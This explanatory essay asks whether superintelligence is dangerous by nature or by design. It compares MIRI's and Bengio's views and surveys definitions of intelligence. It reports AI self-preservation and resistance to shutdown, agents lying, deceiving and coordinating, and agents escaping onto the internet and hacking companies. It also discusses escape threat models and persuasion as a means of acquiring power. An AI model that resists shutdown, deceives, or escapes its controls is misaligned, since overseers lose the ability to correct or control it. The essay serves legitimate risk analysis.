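# Is superintelligence dangerous because of what intelligence is, or because of the goals it is built to serve?

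## The question and what "inherent" means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually imagined as a machine, that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Nobody is known to have built one. The leading AI companies aim to build machines that can do anything a human can, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Several of the people who have thought longest about superintelligence believe it could kill everyone, though they do not all agree on why.

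Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio illustrate the disagreement. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with his colleague Nate Soares. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models. He now leads a team at LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer ones. The two have similar views of how bad things could get, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that Bengio praised the book. But they disagree about the cause. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's companion website, building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs "want" things, so the danger comes with the ability.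 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he blamed the recent misbehaviour of AI agents on the path that companies have chosen and called the outcome "not inevitable".

### Terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" at almost everything, from science to social skills and general wisdom. His later wording, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, means nearly the same thing. The definition requires breadth as well as skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the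 world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was a specialised system, meaning one that is competent in only one domain. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom points out, for example, that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and what, if anything, it would be trying to do.

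An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Bostrom thought that a general superintelligence would be capable of taking initiative and making its own plans, and that "autonomous agent" might therefore describe it better than "tool". This claim goes beyond the definition of superintelligence, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is true.

Calling something an agent doesn't imply that it has feelings. MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win, changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, and never goes easy on anyone. Bengio likewise uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. So the two camps mean roughly the same thing when they talk about what an AI wants.

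A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards another goal. Stockfish's final goal is to win the game. Capturing the opponent's queen is instrumental, and the program will pass up the queen if there is a quicker mate.

Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, or what is good. These can differ, because designers can intend bad things. MIRI uses the word more narrowly, for the technical work of getting a superintelligence to reliably pursue the objectives its makers intended.

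### The standard argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual case for alarm to two premises. The first is that AI may reach a superintelligent level, at which point humans lose control of it. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Müller and Cannon reject the argument because they think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument. He accepts their summary as a fair picture of how many researchers think, and traces the argument to work by Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 and 2014.

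Loss of control concerns how capable the system is. The other premise, that a superintelligence could have any goal, concerns what the capability serves, and it allows for a kind goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) presents Bostrom's warning as conditional, with superintelligence posing an existential risk if its objectives are not aligned with ours. The two premises show only that superintelligence could go very badly. An argument that it probably would needs at least one more premise, and MIRI adds two: most goals lead a capable agent to seek power and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence), and builders have no reliable way to choose the goal.

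### Three senses of "inherent"

Danger would be inherent in superintelligence by definition if a harmless superintelligence were a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Bostrom's definition allows a harmless one. His 2003 paper describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt, and another whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Both fit his definition. MIRI's definition comes closer to implying danger, since it covers AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, and such an AI could presumably defeat humanity. But a definition can establish only that it could, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bengio relies on that possibility alone.

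The more serious version is that the danger arises for almost any goal, once an agent is capable enough. MIRI argues this about shutdown. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, so being switched off is an obstacle. The agent needs no survival instinct; "it suffices that the AI be highly capable and goal-oriented at all." Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's companion site, where they expect the drive to keep rivals away from resources to appear in "just about any intelligence" that understands its situation well enough. MIRI's claim requires a goal as well as capability, while the passage on the companion site assumes open-ended preferences, which no fixed amount of resources would satisfy. Someone who doubts that a very intelligent system must have such preferences can accept the reasoning and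 still deny that it covers every superintelligence.

The danger may instead depend on how a system is built. This is Bengio's position. In an overview of LawZero's approach, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, including Bengio, divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (roughly, what a system has the means to do in its surroundings). They want to increase intelligence while keeping the other two low. The result would be what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain events and assign probabilities to its explanations, but not to achieve anything in the world. How a system is built, in this sense, includes its training, deployment and ownership as well as its software. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, still think that AI could do very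 significant damage if people design or use it badly.

From here on, an inherent concern is a danger that follows from high intelligence itself, or from high intelligence combined with almost any goal. A construction-specific concern is a danger that depends on how people design, train, deploy or own a system, and that another design could avoid.

Yudkowsky and Bengio are closer together than their conclusions suggest. They disagree much less about what a superintelligent agent would do than about whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. Bengio agrees that staying in operation and gaining control would help achieve almost any other goal, but he denies that intelligence has to come with goals. MIRI thinks that it more or less does, because solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". The danger is inherent if MIRI is right, because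 builders then cannot leave out the goals, and construction-specific if Bengio is right.

### A test

One way to sort these claims is to vary design and capability separately. If some designs remove the danger without reducing capability, the danger is construction-specific. If the danger grows as capability increases within a fixed design, capability is contributing to it, though other factors may be too.

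If two cars have the same engine but only one has working brakes, their top speed is the same but the risk is very different, so the danger depends on construction. It also depends on speed, even when the brakes are good. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration the brakes can produce. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h, so brakes that are good enough in town may not be good enough on the motorway. Both halves of the test can come out positive without contradiction, and it would be odd to insist that only one of the two factors really explained a crash.

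To see how far the same holds for AI, let D(c, k) be the danger of a system with capability c and construction k.

- The inherent claim, in its serious form: above some level of capability, D(c, k) is high for nearly every k that gives the system a goal.
- The construction-specific claim: for every c, however high, there is some k that makes D(c, k) low.

Both can be true at once, because "nearly every" leaves room for exceptions. MIRI comes close to holding both. It expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, but regards them as a long-term hope with little bearing on the systems companies will build soon. So "could another design avoid this?" is two questions, whether a safe design exists and whether developers, with the methods they have, could find it and know that they had found it.

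The test is also harder to run on an AI than on a car. A mechanic can change the brakes and leave the engine alone, but MIRI doubts that an AI can be separated into parts this way, because it thinks the machinery that could make a superintelligence dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work. A design can also seem safe at equal capability when it has in fact lost some capability. LawZero's researchers intend to limit what their system can do as well as what it aims at, so it is unclear whether the result would still outperform people in practically every field, including social skills. Since there is no superintelligence to experiment on, the evidence has to come from weaker systems, along with an argument that it applies to a superintelligence too.

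### Where people actually disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what divides people on AI risk. It draws on nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. Two language models independently broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises, and a third merged the results. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk (87 of them) with every pessimistic one (106), leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. For those pairs, the models looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning the first premise on which the two arguments differ.

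On average, 40% of the roots were claims about what causes what and 26% were forecasts, compared with 29% and 11% of the premises in the arguments themselves. Current facts made up 19% of the roots, values 11%, and definitions the remaining 4% or so. One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that superintelligence will come gradually, with time to add guardrails, and that people have no significant incentive to give machines a desire to dominate. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

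The low figure for definitions is fairly weak evidence that the disagreement is about more than the word "intelligence". It is weak because speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them, and because two people can use a word differently without either noticing.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as "Design versus Emergence". One side sees AI as something its builders design and can predict and control, while the other sees a process that will produce unforeseen abilities and failures. The most common pessimistic argument in their catalogue, made by twelve speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, and would push humanity aside. Five optimists replied that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, so a designed machine would lack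 it. Three others held that intelligence itself is no threat and that the risk comes from loss of control, which they thought avoidable.

Only one speaker argued that self-preservation depends on design. In this view, evolved minds have the instinct because it helped their ancestors survive, but the range of possible machine minds is far wider, so whether a machine has it depends on the goals its designers choose. Koçak and colleagues list this argument on the pessimistic side, which makes sense because somebody could still choose a dangerous design.

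These counts reflect who accepted an invitation to one podcast. They are not evidence of who is right, and the researchers do not try to judge that. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the extraction was reliable, but they did not check the later step in which the models located the disagreements.

### Why the question is practical

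In 2025, AI agents began to automate software tasks that take hours, and by March 2026 Anthropic had a model with what Yudkowsky and colleagues call nation-state-level hacking ability. They report that agents at OpenAI got loose onto the internet that summer and hacked other companies. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Bengio warned that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as AIs get better at reasoning and planning.

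The right response depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence itself, the natural policy if no design available to builders is safe. A ban could also appeal to someone who thinks safe designs exist but doubts that companies will use them. Bengio's team at LawZero instead announced a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It covers an AI that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. No such system can be scaled up to superintelligence if high intelligence brings goals with it whatever the builders do.

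## Definitions of intelligence and the values they carry

Whether high intelligence brings goals with it depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If it means only the ability to do a set job well, the goal comes from whoever sets the job. If it includes judging what is worth doing, a very intelligent machine would also be a good judge of its own goals, and the usual fears about it would make less sense. No definition can make a real machine safe or dangerous, but people can build an assumption about goals into a definition and later mistake it for a discovery about machines.

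### Skill at a task

Early AI researchers mostly judged machines by what they could do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chess was a favourite test because researchers assumed that playing it well took planning, learning and the other abilities that strong human players use. Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat Garry Kasparov without these abilities. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), researchers learned from the victory how to build a chess champion, but little about human thinking.

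François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objects to this way of measuring intelligence because developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it vast amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions needed only days to find reliable ways to win. Chollet points out that, with enough examples, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game.

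Here the goal is separate from the intelligence. Deep Blue's programmers decided that it would play to win, and a program that played to lose could have used the same search through possible moves. This is the simplest version of the hyper-specialised conception of intelligence, which treats intelligence as only skill at a set task, or at finding means to set ends, with no ends of its own.

More intelligence of this kind means better performance at the same task, so whether it adds danger depends partly on the task. A stronger Deep Blue would win more games without becoming dangerous. But a system that only found security holes in software could do great damage if its owners wanted it to, and more skill would make the damage worse.

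### Achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter based this definition on what existing definitions had in common, and they wanted it to apply to any system, from a fly to a supercomputer. They also wanted it to capture the difference between Deep Blue, which would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess, and Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player. Theirs is a definition of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal is given.

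To make the definition precise, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

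An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
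- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect, on average, in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
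- Σ means "add these up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 has done better than someone who fits a complicated polynomial to the same numbers and predicts 58. Under this weighting, agents who reason the first way score higher on average.

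Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.6 in each scores (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) × 0.6 = 0.525, slightly more than the specialist, although it doesn't get the full reward in any of them. If the specialist did well only in the most complex environment, it would score just 0.125. Deep Blue is this kind of specialist, since the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

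Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula defines intelligence, but any practical test could only approximate it.

The rewards come from outside the agent. One environment might reward making paperclips and another melting them down, and an agent with a high score would do well in both. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal always has the same goal, such as getting treats, but the trainer decides what earns a treat. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that monitors the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent must not control its own reward in their model, because it could then give itself the maximum forever. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

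An agent with a very high score would be hard to stop if it were earning its reward in ways that harmed people, and just as effective at curing diseases if it were rewarded for that. So the threat from more intelligence of this kind depends on the reward and on what the agent does to get it, and the formula specifies neither.

Legg and Hutter's definition assumes that the system is pursuing something. They allow that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective, but they set that case aside because nobody could observe its intelligence or get any use from it. They also criticise other tests for being passive, because the system answers set questions without having to act on its surroundings. One of these, the C-Test, asks for the next or missing letter in a sequence such as a, d, g, j. In their view, "succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator!"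 But an insightful spectator is roughly what Bengio wants to build. His Scientist AI would score well on their measure where correct predictions were rewarded, and perhaps badly elsewhere. Someone who starts from Legg and Hutter's definition will find it natural that a superintelligence must be an agent, but this follows from what they chose to measure and isn't evidence that Bengio's design would fail.

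### Learning from little experience

Chollet agrees that intelligence has to be general, but he locates it in learning. He considers a finished chess program no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start (its "priors"), how much relevant experience it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled.

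Chollet calls the gap between practice and test generalisation difficulty, and he measures it by program length. He counts the bits needed to derive the shortest program that copes with the test from the shortest one that was perfect in practice, then divides by the test program's full length. If the test program is 100 bits long and 30 bits are enough to derive it from the practice program, the difficulty is 0.3. The simplest lesson from practice can mislead. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

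In Chollet's definition, too, the goal is outside the system. The function that scores the system's answers is part of the task, and people decide which tasks are worth including. Chollet assumes that the intelligent system (IS) tries to score well, but writes, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." His definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

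AI systems have recently become much better at this. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, in March. Humans could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with its hidden reasoning preserved between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected people to remain more efficient. It does not claim that Astra matches humans in general, because the games are small and predictable compared with the real world.

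Counting actions measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. The count shows how much experience the model needed in each game, but not what it had already learned in training, which would be among its priors. The games rely on basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, so training has less to contribute, though it probably still helps.

ARC Prize also lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, but players have to work out which final state the designer had in mind. A system could be excellent at finding this unstated goal without having any preference of its own about how the game should end, so including the ability need not make a system's own goals part of the definition of intelligence.

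An efficient learner could pick up a dangerous skill with little practice, so a test of what it can do today would be a poor guide to what it could do next month. This is a reason to worry about having more of this kind of intelligence, even in a system that has done nothing wrong. Whether the system would use the skill is a separate question. In one set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code inside a sealed environment and saw no evidence that it tried to get out. This is mildly reassuring, but the games gave it little reason to try.

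### A faculty of the whole person

An older tradition treats goals, or something close to them, as part of intelligence. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas distinguished "intellect", the direct grasp of a truth, from "reason", the step-by-step process of reaching a judgement, and saw them as two operations of one intelligence. In the Vatican's account, this intelligence belongs to the whole person and shapes everything the person does, including "willing, loving, choosing, and desiring". An artisan who can see a form in raw material has it, as does a friend who knows the right thing to say. The Vatican holds that intelligence, properly understood, includes an orientation towards what is true and good.

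AI researchers, by contrast, use "intelligence" functionally, to mean the ability to produce suitable responses by whatever method. The Vatican grants that AI can perform tasks very quickly but denies that it can think. It says that AI has no body or life history and cannot currently replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

If intelligence includes caring about the right things, it is hard to see how more of it could be a threat. The Vatican says that people can exercise their reason "well or poorly", so it allows that clever people can behave badly. But someone who became more intelligent in the full sense would be better at seeing what is good and more drawn to it. The paperclip maker in Bostrom's example would not be intelligent in this sense, however good it was at achieving its goal.

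Including moral discernment in the definition of intelligence is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine could have an enormous Legg-Hutter score without it, and refusing to call that machine intelligent would not make it any weaker. Someone who hopes that a truly intelligent machine would be kind needs a reason to think that companies are building machines with this richer kind of intelligence, and the Vatican says they are not. The same difference between definitions underlies Müller and Cannon's complaint that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, finds three senses in Bostrom's book alone.

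### Is there a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single line of intelligence with insects near one end, humans somewhere along it and superintelligence far beyond, as talk of machines becoming "more intelligent than us" suggests. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they see no neutral way to decide how much each of the many possible goals and environments should count. One reasonable model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different figure.

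The toy case has this problem. Suppose we switch to a reference computer on which the second environment takes 3 bits to describe instead of 2. The weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist falls to 0.45 and loses, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference computer can reorder agents and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference computer is simple.

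Chollet also rejects a universal scale, but he would measure machines against human intelligence, since human tasks are the only ones people can meaningfully assess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find that arbitrary too. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans can't detect electrical fields in water. They suggest dropping the ranking and asking how much an intelligence resembles our own. They call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and makes mistakes that few humans would make. An image classifier may name thousands of objects correctly but fail on a picture altered in ways no person can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to a human falling for an optical illusion, which nobody takes as proof that humans are stupid.

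Events in 2026 partly support them. By July, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but had done poorly on the benchmark's puzzle games. Some of that unevenness came from the test set-up, as the title suggests, and Astra had nearly cleared the games by September. Other gaps remain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models that had attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its overall capability index.

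The argument against ranking intelligence on a single line is a problem for any claim that danger rises with intelligence, including the simple version of D(c, k) above, which treats capability c as one number. If capability is a long list of separate abilities, "above some level of capability" has no clear meaning until we specify which abilities. The ones that matter for control probably include strategy, persuasion and hacking. A system could be superhuman at those and still be bad at counting objects in a picture, so it could be dangerous without being a superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

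Some agents can be ranked without agreeing on how much each environment should count. An agent that scored 1, 0.7 and 0.7 in the toy environments would beat both the specialist and the generalist under any weighting, because it is at least as good as either of them everywhere and better somewhere. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to this across virtually all domains, so the concept still makes sense if intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is a prediction that people will keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from human brains. They may be right, but a few remaining advantages would offer little protection unless they helped people keep control.

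Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that an AI's goals are "imposed by its makers", whereas an animal's goals arise from its own needs. If so, the danger would depend on how the AI is built, but they make the claim in passing, as one of the ways AI is strange, and do not defend it.

### A word with a history

Some critics think that the concept of intelligence does harm before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) argues that people have long used the concept to justify putting some groups above others. He describes its role in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism, where the dominant group could present its power as the natural result of greater intelligence. In its report on one of Cave's talks, CSaP, a science policy centre in Cambridge, traces this history back to Plato and Aristotle, who valued thinking highly.

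Intelligence tests turned this ranking into numbers. Alfred Binet designed the first modern test in 1905 for children with learning problems. Lewis Terman adapted it at Stanford, and the US Army later used related tests to classify recruits, as Legg and Hutter recount in their survey. Cave links the history of testing to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

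Cave thinks that this history still affects the debate about AI, and that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fear of superintelligence. People who have absorbed the idea that the cleverest are entitled to rule, and generally do, will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. The same idea could also do harm if people handed decisions to a machine because they thought its intelligence gave it a right to make them.

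This is a good reason to distrust any argument that goes straight from "smarter" to "in charge". It is a weaker objection to MIRI's case, which doesn't depend on rank. The shutdown argument would apply equally to an agent that nobody considered superior. Explaining why people find a conclusion attractive can show that they believed it too easily, but not that it is false.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is concerned with how talk of "superhuman" AI affects people's view of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes an exchange with Bengio at a machine-learning conference in 2023. She asked him how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor accepts that it might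 be, in some sense, but she objects to treating everything a person does as a task with an efficient solution. She writes that someone who plays with a child that way is "doing it wrong".

Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition suits a company that plans to sell the work, and it leaves out anything that has no market price. Vallor argues that once people accept such definitions, they start to see themselves as slow and inefficient machines. She thinks schools already treat children this way when they drill them to produce expected answers. She adds that if task performance were enough, the British computer Colossus would have been superhuman in the Second World War, because it broke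 codes faster than people could.

Vallor's evidence for the effect on people is mostly anecdotal. For instance, when someone points out at a lecture that ChatGPT is only generating likely sequences of words, another person will often reply, in all seriousness, "But so are we." Showing that talk of superhuman AI causes this attitude would take surveys or experiments, and, as Vallor says, industrial employers were treating workers as machines long before anyone used the phrase. But her complaint about the definitions doesn't depend on that evidence, because the definitions do measure people by their output, and whoever wrote them could have chosen otherwise.

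None of this settles what a capable machine would do. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence systems is dangerous, but denies that anyone needs the word "superhuman" to explain the danger. Legg and Hutter similarly say that a machine with a very high score on their measure would be an impressively powerful piece of technology, whether or not people agreed to call it intelligent. They think it matters whether the machine understands anything only if understanding affects how well it performs.

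A critic can replace "intelligence" in the argument with "ability to get results in a wide range of situations," and the worry about losing control of such a machine stays much the same. But the new wording makes it more obvious that anyone who predicts harm from the machine still has to explain which results it would pursue, since a measure of ability doesn't specify them.

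## The argument that specialised intelligence is not a threat in itself

If a measure of ability doesn't specify what a machine would pursue, it is tempting to conclude that ability by itself can't threaten anyone. Three of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study said roughly this. No single author gives the whole argument, but one way to reconstruct it is:

1. Intelligence, understood as skill at a set task or at finding means to set ends, contains no ends of its own.
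2. A threat needs harmful ends and the means to act on them.
3. So intelligence alone is not sufficient for a threat.
4. So the danger lies in the ends, and in whatever connects the intelligence to action.

The claim that intelligence contains no goals comes from definitions like Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's, which leave the goal to whoever sets the task. The claim is true by definition for intelligence defined this way, but it doesn't establish whether a machine that developers train to be intelligent would acquire goals in the process, as MIRI expects.

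Sotos (2021) defends the claim about means in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that an intelligence, however smart or evil, cannot affect anyone's life if it can neither communicate with the outside world nor move anything in it. He separates the "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and words.

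The other half of the second premise, that a threat needs harmful ends, is too strong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that harm can arise without malicious intent, for instance when a well-meaning user follows a wrong recommendation. The premise is more plausible if "harmful ends" includes goals that sound innocent but lead to harm, like making paperclips, and if accidents are treated as a separate problem.

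With that repair, the third step follows. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that superhuman cognitive performance "does not, by itself, establish existential danger". Sotos's fourth step is that the potential for catastrophe lies in the peripheral systems. His example is Joseph Stalin, whose brain was not superintelligent but was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. The same brain in Switzerland could not have caused those deaths.

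But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A spark can't start a fire without fuel and oxygen, but that doesn't mean the danger lies only in the fuel. Reaching the fourth step requires showing that extra intelligence adds little danger once the ends and the connections are in place. That is more plausible for some kinds of intelligence than for others.

### Two meanings of "specialised"

"Specialised intelligence" can mean a system limited to one domain, like Deep Blue in chess. It can also mean instrumental intelligence, which can work in any domain and is specialised only in that it leaves the choice of ends to someone else. Neither has ends of its own, but the first is more reassuring than the second.

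Two specialised systems are Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both play to win, but they choose only among legal moves on a board. Making either one stronger only improves its moves, because it cannot consider anything else. Stockfish will not try to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it has no way to represent being unplugged.

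A machine with the same goal might be dangerous if it could consider any means of achieving it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. (Stephen Omohundro later built a well-known argument on a similar machine.) Minsky's machine has a goal as modest as Stockfish's. Real chess programs are harmless because they can't look for means outside the game, a limit that instrumental intelligence doesn't have.

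This matters for the premise about means. People can give a chess program intelligence without giving it the means to act, but the two are harder to separate in a system with instrumental intelligence, because such a system is good at finding means. A completely isolated machine would still be unable to act. But Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, and cites Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution. A machine that can talk to people already has one way to act, and if it is persuasive enough, it may be able to get others.

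The argument is fairly good for specialised systems in harmless domains but much weaker for superintelligence, which is broad by definition. The safety of chess programs is not evidence that a machine able to find means to any end would be just as safe. Sotos distinguishes the two by calling a system that far exceeds humans in only one or a few domains a "savant". His examples range from a pocket calculator to software that predicts how proteins fold.

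### Many services instead of one agent

Perhaps a large collection of specialised systems could do everything people want from a superintelligence. Drexler (2019) calls this "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He observes that AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate one at a time. The resulting services would include one that develops new services. Progress could then speed up as AI improved AI, without any single system rewriting itself, and people would eventually have a service for nearly every task.

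Drexler's standard example is a translation service, which could be far better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate. He thinks people have imagined advanced AI as a mind because they know intelligence from minds, and that agents would be just one kind of product among many. Together, these products would be extremely capable, though they might not count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, for the same reason that the scientific community doesn't.

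Drexler's ideas about how to keep a service narrow changed between the two reports. In 2015, he wanted to control what each system knew. Developers would use an advanced AI to produce the smallest possible system that could still learn well. Shrinking it would remove most of its knowledge of the world, since facts take up space. Vocabulary, for example, is bulky and impossible to guess, but easy to teach later. Developers would then teach each copy of the small system a single field. One might learn to design hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about politics. Each would work on assigned problems with a fixed amount of computing power and finish by delivering an answer.

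By 2019, Drexler was arguing that a system could have a narrow task without having narrow knowledge. Translation, for example, improves with broad knowledge because the system has to understand what the text is about. This view is more realistic, but it gives up a safeguard. An aircraft-design system with no concept of a person can't plan to deceive one, but a translation system trained on most of the internet might be able to, so its safety depends on how its developers trained it and what they let it do. Drexler expects that optimising a system hard for a bounded task will constrain what else it can do, but if he is wrong, the translation system is a general intelligence with a narrow job.

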